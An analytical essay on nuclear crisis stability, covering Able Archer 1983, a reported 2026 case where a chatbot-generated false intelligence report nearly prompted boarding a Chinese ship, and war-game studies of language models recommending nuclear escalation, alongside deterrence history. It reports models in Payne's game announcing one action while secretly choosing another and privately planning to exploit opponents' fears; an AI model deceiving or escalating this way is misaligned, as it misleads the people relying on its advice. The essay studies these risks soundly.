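From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer, which consisted mostly of messages between headquarters. But the autumn had been tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The exercise was also less routine than usual. National Security Archive (2013) found from declassified chronologies that it had at least four new components, including new release procedures and practice in moving command to an alternate war headquarters.

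Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. According to the 1990 review, as reported in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, they moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, flew an unusual number of reconnaissance flights and stayed at higher readiness until the exercise ended. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters also sent its stations an urgent but mistaken message that American bases had gone on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American air force intelligence chief in Germany, saw some of the Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. Raising it would have given Soviet officers a real American alert to report.

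Some Soviet commanders clearly took the exercise seriously. Historians disagree about whether the leaders in Moscow thought a nuclear attack was imminent.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, concluded in February 1990 that the Soviets had been genuinely worried and that some of their forces had prepared to preempt or answer a NATO attack. Its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, according to the National Security Archive. The board wrote that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." The Archive released the review in 2015 after a 12-year effort, and its *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* concludes from it that the war scare was real.

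American analysts disagreed about this at the time. They wrote a series of assessments and counter-assessments between 1983 and 1990, according to the National Security Archive. An official estimate from May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was propaganda against the new missiles.

The historian Simon Miles defends a similar view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Journal of Cold War Studies, 2020), using archives from the former Soviet bloc. He argues that RYaN was still under development in 1983 and was not ready to guide a decision about war. Soviet-bloc intelligence knew that Able Archer was an annual exercise and followed it closely, as it had followed earlier ones. Soviet leaders did not act as if they expected to be bombed that week. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then the second most senior officer on the Soviet general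 staff, later told an American journalist that he did not remember Able Archer. RYaN continued until 1991, well after Mikhail Gorbachev had made peace with the West, which suggests that it had become routine.

Miles is more convincing than the 1990 review about the Soviet leaders. The review relied mainly on Western witnesses and on Gordievsky, none of whom had witnessed Andropov's deliberations, and nobody has produced a Politburo record that shows panic over the exercise. The review is stronger on the armed forces. American documents published in 2021, after Miles's article, report that Soviet air units in East Germany received orders to load nuclear bombs onto some of their aircraft. A commander might give such an order because he expected an attack, or as a prudent but risky precaution because he could not rule one out. The documents don't show which reason applied.

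Able Archer is weak evidence that paranoid deterrence nearly caused a nuclear war. RYaN gathered evidence in a way that favoured alarm, but Soviet leaders seem not to have acted on it. The same reports could have been more dangerous if they had arrived during a worse crisis, alongside an American alert.

President Reagan learned of the Soviet fears partly through British intelligence. He may have overestimated them, but with good results. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should tell them nobody intended to do so. The following January he gave a conciliatory speech. Although his intelligence agencies remained divided, he wanted to meet the Soviet leaders in person and find out whether they were scared, according to the National Security Archive. Reagan gave up very little by reassuring them, since he was still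 deploying missiles.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN in September. The events went roughly as follows:

1. An analyst in special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
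2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
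5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called off the boarding.

This account depends on anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four of them told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two described the boarding party and the aircraft. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators have since asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relied on the same public reporting and did not independently establish what happened.

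One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which seems too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea would have been more dangerous, particularly in the middle of a war, since the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have been nearby, but war would still have required several further decisions in Washington and Beijing. The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies could make such mistakes without using a chatbot.

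Nothing in the reporting suggests that the analyst set out to find a threat, but a shipment of nuclear parts was believable because the United States was fighting a war to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. As with the reports from KGB stations, readers could not see how weak the report's basis was. A human analyst who is guessing will often write "possibly", but this guess was in the standard format and looked like a finding, so the commanders had no reason to doubt it until somebody checked where it came from.

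The boarding plan took long enough for that check to happen, but an operation that had to begin within minutes might have left no time for it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no common rules for catching them. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that older intelligence officials, including some who broadly favour using AI, said it had put analysts under pressure to report faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. But if China's forces use AI to find targets and move units more quickly, an American military that checks everything by hand could be too slow to defend itself. A sensible rule might be to spend more time checking when an action could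 start a fight with a nuclear-armed state and can safely wait, as the boarding could.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the incident got little attention because the public was busy worrying about AI systems turning on humanity. The two worries don't compete much, since better checks on what AI systems produce would help with both.

### Language models in simulated crises

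The chatbot in the ship incident got a fact wrong, but even an accurate model could push its users towards war if it tends to recommend force. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but models may still write the summaries and options that those humans read. Researchers have put models into invented crises to try to measure how readily they recommend force.

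In the best-known early study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, run eight invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

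Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

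In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike against the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model took each of these steps in its games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
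| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level both times, although one of these was already a large nuclear campaign. The player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the escalation. In their private reasoning, models sometimes planned to exploit this, since the opponent might now believe they were reckless.

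GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in scenarios without a deadline, and it lost all of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. In a scenario about the survival of its regime, it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later it still chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. One game is not enough to tell whether this bias was the reason it escalated.

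The game rewarded escalation, so these percentages should not be read as the chance that a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that held back therefore lost ground unless its opponent did the same. The briefings also told one side that its opponent's appetite for risk was dangerously high, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might never return. A player who takes such a game seriously has good reason to escalate, whatever it would advise a president. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, he also cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

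The rules explain less well why no model made a concession in the whole tournament, even though the list of options included eight, the mildest of them minimal. When the models backed down at all, they only reduced the violence. Opponents' restraint did not reliably lead them to hold back either. When GPT-5.2 played cautiously, the others often treated its caution as permission to push harder. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of a scenario about an alliance without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Whether a crisis spiralled therefore depended partly on who was playing, as it does with human leaders.

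A simpler experiment shows how much small changes in a prompt can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. Each model answered 30 times under each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese when its side was already winning and had no need to strike. In a separate test, telling the model to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, and telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, lowered it to 37%. Five of the nine models launched under nearly every condition in every language.

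Touchent used a game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. In the game, launching always won, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis, where the enemy might retaliate. The difference in launch rates between the two languages is more informative, because the strategic situation was the same in both.

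The largest test so far avoids some of these problems. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts in international relations write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising, asked eight models every question five times with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The models earned no points for their answers. In the crisis scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and every model chose actual use in less than 2%.

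These rates are far lower than Payne's, but the two can't be compared directly because Payne counted whole games, in which a model had many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Even so, the low rate of nuclear use suggests that the rules of Payne's game explain a good part of its results. Nuclear threats still matter, because they can frighten a rival into raising its own alert even if nobody means to carry them out.

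Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of fear. They added one sentence saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, by 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and by 4.1 for GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the rise.

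The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This difference could come from prejudice in their training data, or from information about North Korea's doctrine, which threatens early nuclear use. The researchers did not put the same questions to human experts, so they could not say whether the models were more warlike than people would be. They cite an earlier war game about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

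The multiple-choice format leaves out much of what a real adviser would do, such as asking for more information or sending a private message to the other side. When the researchers repeated a sample of the crisis questions with "None of the above" as an extra answer, the models chose it 19% of the time. Most often, they did so to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asks once will see a single confident answer with a rationale, and won't know that another run might have given a different one.

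## Forces built to survive an attack

A government that could lose its nuclear weapons within half an hour has to act on warnings from its analysts and computers before it can check them. But if a government is sure of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it has time to check, and its rival has little to gain from a surprise attack. This is the main reason governments pay for submarines that hide in the ocean and silos that can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

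In the 1950s many people assumed that this certainty came with the bomb itself. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed. "Deterrence, however, is not automatic," he wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which reached a wide readership through *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. One journalist had argued that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs, a Soviet attack would be foolish. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive. Even in strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

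Wohlstetter lists six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and surviving an attack is only one of them. The force must also be safe and affordable to run for years in peacetime, receive the order to fire, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past the enemy's defences and destroy its targets despite shelters. Failure at any one of the six prevents retaliation. Buying more weapons may not help much, because attacking them can be cheap. By Wohlstetter's figures, a $16 million missile could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron that cost $500 million.

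### How many weapons survive

Suppose a country keeps 400 missiles in silos, as the United States does today, and an enemy fires two warheads at each. Each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, whether or not the other one fails. A silo survives only if both fail, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening, so 16 missiles survive on average. The chance that the enemy destroys all 400 is about one in twelve million.

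Sixteen missiles could still destroy several cities, but each must first clear the four remaining hurdles. If each missile has a 90% chance at each hurdle, about ten reach and destroy their targets. The 80% is also a guess, since nobody has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once. If both warheads aimed at a silo tend to fail for the same reason, such as a badly designed fuse, the second adds little and as many as 80 missiles might survive. This uncertainty should make a cautious attacker hesitate, but Wohlstetter warned defenders not to count on that, because an attacker knows more about its own missiles than the defenders do.

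Four submarines at sea, each with 20 missiles that carry four warheads apiece, would add 320 warheads. If the enemy can't find the submarines, all 320 survive, and destroying the silos does little to protect the enemy's cities. But submarines are easy targets in port, and at sea it can be hard to get an order to them, especially if the enemy has destroyed the radio stations on land.

### Missiles with many warheads

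From about 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union fitted some missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. At two warheads per silo, a missile with ten warheads can attack five silos and will destroy 4.8 of them on average. It is also a tempting target, because two enemy warheads will probably destroy the missile and all ten of its warheads.

The table compares two arms races that end with each side having 1,000 warheads in silos. In both cases one side strikes first, and each warhead it fires has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets.

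| Each side has | Warheads the attacker fires | Attacker's warheads left | Defender's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 200, at 100 silos | 800 | 40 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 1,000, at 500 silos | 0 | 520 |

With ten-warhead missiles, the attacker uses a fifth of its force to destroy nearly all of the enemy's, whereas with single-warhead missiles it uses its whole force and still faces 520 warheads. Putting the same number of warheads on fewer missiles lowers the threshold at which a frightened government would do better to strike first.

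Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, disputes this conclusion. He argues that silo missiles with many warheads can make a crisis safer if their owner plans to wait until it has confirmed an attack before firing them (quoted in romeosquared.eu, 2021). The four surviving missiles in the example still carry 40 warheads, which is probably enough to deter most governments. Soviet planners seem to have been satisfied with similar odds. In one document, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Podvig's argument works as long as a government is content to destroy a few dozen targets in revenge. A government that wants to destroy the enemy's remaining forces, or fears that the enemy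 could intercept 40 warheads, will be under more pressure to fire early.

### Launching before the warheads land

Another way to save missiles in silos is to fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive. This policy, called launch on warning, became practical for the United States in the early 1970s, when its satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles fired from Soviet territory, but would give much less for missiles fired from a submarine near the U.S. coast.

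According to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), Harold Brown, a former secretary of the air force, thought in 1970 that an attack on American silos would be "relatively risky and unattractive" if the United States might launch its missiles before the incoming warheads landed. This possibility can deter an attack even if the government never intends to launch early. If the enemy sees an even chance that the 400 silos will be empty when its warheads land, it must expect an average of 208 missiles in return, instead of 16. President Reagan later adopted roughly this position in a directive, which said that the United States should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do.

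Critics inside the government thought launch on warning was reckless. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough, and that American missiles fired this way would mostly hit empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis. The main difficulty is that nobody can recall a missile. Bombers, by contrast, could take off on a doubtful warning and turn back unless they received an order to go on, a procedure that Wohlstetter praised. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, criticised keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, but neither ended the practice.

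### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

Odom had experienced a false alarm himself. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned him to report that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine-launched missile and indicated with high confidence that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, he wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Odom found the call "chilling" and had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

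Five weeks later, on 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The American reply was sharp, and Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought it insulting.

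Odom had wanted a sharp reply to Brezhnev's letter. *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, his memo to the national security adviser, called the letter an opening shot in a propaganda campaign. Brezhnev may well have hoped to embarrass Carter, but the Soviet Union was within range of American missiles and had good reason to fear American false alarms. Odom himself had just warned that the systems were unreliable.

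In June 1980 a computer chip that cost 46 cents failed at NORAD. The computer regularly sent other command posts a count of incoming missiles, which was normally zero, and the faulty chip began to replace some of the zeroes with twos. Podvig reconstructs what followed on 3 June in an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023):

1. At about 2:25 a.m. screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed 200.
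2. About two minutes after the first display, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. NORAD's radars and satellites showed nothing, and by 2:40 NORAD had judged the information false.
4. At 2:49 a duty officer in the Pentagon nevertheless called a higher-level conference. Under standing procedures, this led a flying command post in the Pacific to take off.
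5. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

Three days later the fault returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Brown, by then secretary of defense, sent Carter a memo about the alarms, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980). He described the computer problem as very serious but was confident that people would catch such errors before the United States took any offensive action. Podvig, however, concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the sensors had detected no attack, yet they carried on through their checklists, which had no step for distrusting the display.

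Nobody came close to launching a missile in any of these cases, which supports Brown. But they all happened when few people expected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have ended worse in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

The best-known false alarm came at a tense time. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a computer at a Soviet satellite control centre reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellite pictures did not show a launch, the system was new and unreliable, and Petrov did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal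 in difficult light.

In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's judgement but thinks the danger was smaller than is implied by the common claim that he saved the world. At least three higher command posts would have assessed the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. Until then, the leaders could at most have sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later launch order.

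The Soviet Union had chosen this policy around 1970, after a dispute among missile designers so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". Waiting to retaliate until after an attack meant accepting the loss of much of the land-based force, but Soviet leaders did not have to trust their early-warning system, which failed often. In 1978 a radar commander in the Far East showed a visiting party official a simulated attack from China without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

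Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, believed that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and Russian plans. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed Russia to respond with nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that this wording may serve mainly to keep attackers guessing and sees little sign that the basic procedure has changed. If Podvig is right about 1983, the policy of waiting protected the world more than any one officer could have, and the same alarm would be more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning.

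### Delegated authority and Perimeter

An enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it. One defence is to let more people give the order. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. According to Blair, these commanders had to wait for confirmation that an attack was under way. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

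Letting more people order retaliation makes it more likely that someone survives to do so, but each additional person might also launch by mistake. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of killing any one person who can order retaliation. If only the president can give the order, the enemy has an 80% chance of preventing it. If 20 commanders in different places can each give it, the chance that all of them die is about 1%. But if each also has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly launching during a crisis, the risk of a mistaken launch rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Locks that open only with a code from the capital reduce this risk, but commanders can't retaliate if the capital is destroyed before it sends the code.

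Soviet leaders worried about both dangers. Their engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Podvig describes its main steps:

1. Leaders who suspected an attack would send the preliminary command while they still could.
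2. A reserve command post would check whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and whether it had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.
3. If both were true, the post could launch special rockets that would transmit the order to fire directly to missiles in their silos.

Podvig reports that Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand," never operated automatically, though people often describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode, which they would have announced to the enemy during a crisis, but the idea did not win enough support.

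A *Wired* article quoted in *Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying* (Braverman, 2009) explains that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning could send the preliminary command and wait, because retaliation would follow an attack even if he died. If the warning proved false, no missiles would be launched.

Perimeter sensibly applied the principle that a government sure it can retaliate does not need to hurry. But the final decision could fall to a few officers in a bunker with very little information, possibly after an accidental explosion and a breakdown in communications. Blair was uneasy about combining so few people with so much automation. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter American planners who were unaware of it, even if it calmed the leaders in Moscow who knew.

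### Weapons that threaten the other side's retaliation

Many governments want more than the ability to retaliate. They buy accurate missiles that can destroy silos, sensors that can find submarines and mobile launchers, and interceptors that can shoot down warheads. They usually say the purpose is to limit damage if war comes anyway.

There is a serious case for preparing to limit the damage of a war as well as to retaliate. Deterrence can fail through an accident, and a government that has prepared only for revenge has done nothing to protect its people. Wohlstetter thought that no defence could prevent enormous damage from a carefully planned surprise attack. But a war that began by accident might open with a small, disorganised strike, and then shelters, interceptors and attacks on the enemy's remaining forces might mean 120 million American survivors instead of 50 million. These measures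 may also make promises to allies more credible, since a president who could limit the harm to American cities has less reason to abandon Seoul or Tokyo. Threatening missiles is also easier to defend morally than threatening cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* records that *Air Force* magazine replied to Wohlstetter in 1959 that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal".

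The objection to weapons aimed at missile silos is that they work best for the side that attacks first, because a warhead that hits an empty silo achieves nothing. Critics of the George W. Bush administration's missile shield made a similar objection, which applies even to a weak defence. Suppose a country can intercept 20 missiles. If its enemy fires 400 missiles, 380 get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the country strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 16 missiles, it may be able to stop them all.

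The four submarines would prevent this as long as they stayed hidden. If better tracking gave an attacker a 90% chance of destroying each one before it fired, only about 32 of their 320 warheads would survive on average, with about a two in three chance that none did. The submarines' owner would notice the better tracking but could not tell whether its rival meant to use the tracking only after an attack.

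Wohlstetter warned that missiles placed near the Soviet Union might be too exposed to retaliate but still very good for a surprise attack, so they would do more to provoke a war than to deter one. He added that it would be a mistake to suspect a democracy of planning such an attack, but Soviet planners had no reason to share that confidence. The first unified American nuclear war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included an option to strike first on warning that a Soviet attack was coming.

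American officials made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when they thought the Soviet Union was building its new missiles to be able to disarm the United States. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan to do so. It also showed less interest than the United States in limiting damage, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019).

Both arguments depend partly on how much these weapons raise the chance of war. Wohlstetter's figures imply that the preparations would reduce American deaths in a war from 125 million to about 55 million, in a country that then had about 175 million people. They would therefore save American lives on average unless they more than doubled the chance of war. Nobody can measure that chance well. Supporters can point to President Kennedy, who was not tempted by superiority in weapons. When he learned that even an American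 first strike would lead to 30 million American deaths, he concluded that it was "not possible for us". But his adversary could not have known that, and a frightened rival may respond by making its own missiles ready to launch faster.

Shelters and hardened silos avoid most of this trade-off because they protect people and weapons without directly threatening a rival's missiles, though a very suspicious rival might see even shelters as preparation for war. Better submarine tracking and better warheads for destroying silos are much harder to justify as purely defensive. Interceptors fall in between, depending on how many there are and how large a force the rival would have left after an attack.

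### American missile defence and China's build-up in 2026

The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which it has long said are meant for missiles from North Korea. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger shield, since named Golden Dome, to defend against attacks from major powers as well. The shield is still under development and is to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to have it working before the end of his term.

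China is building nuclear weapons faster than any other country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads. Since 2020 it has been building about 350 silos for intercontinental missiles, more than Russia has, mostly in three desert fields in the north. The Pentagon reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, although commercial satellite pictures have not shown loading on that scale. Some Chinese missiles can carry several warheads.

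The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile. Earlier American forecasts were sometimes far too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but even in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

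China's fear of losing its ability to retaliate explains much of this build-up. For decades its nuclear force was so small that an American first strike followed by missile defences might have left it with very little. The northern silos are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Attacking all 320 with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, even if many silos were empty. Kristensen and colleagues list protection against a first strike and against missile defences among China's likely motives, along with national prestige and a wish for greater striking power.

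However, China does not need so many silos just to ensure that some of its missiles survive an attack. It already has mobile launchers that can hide in tunnels across large mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues think that no enemy could be sure of destroying them all. Silos are fixed and easy to find. They make most sense if China wants to make an enemy use up many warheads, overwhelm a missile defence or be able to launch on warning.

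The evidence on whether China plans to launch on warning is mixed. China has probably put at least five early-warning satellites into orbit, and its rocket force practises launching after a warning. In one exercise in 2021, a commander learned that an enemy missile would hit in five minutes and ordered his unit to fire from where it stood. But China probably still stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, and it maintains its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and colleagues note that the same preparations could instead help China disperse its forces in a crisis. The recent purges of senior rocket officers also make President Xi Jinping less likely to hand the rocket force warheads in peacetime.

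Supporters of Golden Dome can point out that China started its silos five years before Trump announced the shield. China can reply that American missile defences are much older than the silos, and that a shield against major powers confirms its fears. A shield that could stop a few dozen warheads would have alarmed China when it had about 200, but would matter much less if it had 1,000, which gives it a reason to keep building.

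A larger Chinese nuclear force could make a crisis safer, because leaders who feel sure they can retaliate have less reason to overreact. But it could also make them more willing to attack Taiwan with conventional forces, if they think nuclear weapons will deter the United States from escalating. The Pentagon believes that China might even use nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule, even though such a defeat would endanger the government rather than the population.

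China's DF-26 missile would be especially dangerous in such a war. It can reach Guam and carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and China has about 300 launchers for it. American officers who saw crews preparing one to attack a base might not know which kind of warhead it carried. Commanders at the base would have only minutes to find out, even if secure forces at home gave both governments more time.

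## War plans, hotlines and agreed limits

A government whose missiles can survive an attack has time to think, but it still needs to know what it will do if fighting starts anyway. The second aim of military preparation is to keep a crisis or a war from becoming unlimited. A government therefore needs war plans that give it a choice, and a way to show its enemy where it intends to stop.

### A plan for one enormous attack

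In December 1960 the Pentagon approved the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which for the first time combined the nuclear weapons of the American air force, navy and army in one attack. A full American first strike would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004). The targets included at least 130 cities. If the Soviet Union attacked by surprise, the American forces on alert would still send about 1,700 weapons. The writer Fred Kaplan found an estimate in navy papers on the plan that the full attack would kill 285 million people. That estimate was probably too low, because the planners thought mainly about blast and underestimated fire.

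The planners also wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target. Their standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked Nagasaki itself. Eisenhower said that the first report he received on the plan frightened the devil out of him.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) is the text of a briefing on the plan that President Kennedy received in September 1961. It lists 14 options, which differed only in how long the forces had to get ready. The president could also spare most targets in eastern Europe, or order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. The chiefs advised against such changes because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear their path, and any weapons the president held back might not survive.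 The chiefs also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell a limited attack from a total one. About 800 of the aim points were military, but many lay near cities, and the fallout would kill millions in any case.

That last argument is strong, because an enemy that cannot tell an attack is limited has no reason to limit its reply.

### The search for smaller attacks

Kennedy's officials pushed for more options, and the next version of the plan included options for attacking only military targets. One insider called the result "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the plan still had five main options in 1971, and the smallest used about 3,200 weapons.

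President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger heard their first briefing in January 1969 and thought no enemy would believe such threats. A president might well kill tens of millions of people in revenge for the destruction of American cities, but probably not because Soviet troops had taken a town in Germany. In January 1974 Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear attacks. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, defended the change in a report to Congress, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reprints in part. He wrote that a president needed choices "other than suicide or surrender". The United States could answer a small attack with a small one and keep most of its weapons in reserve. An enemy whose cities were still standing would have a reason to spare American ones.

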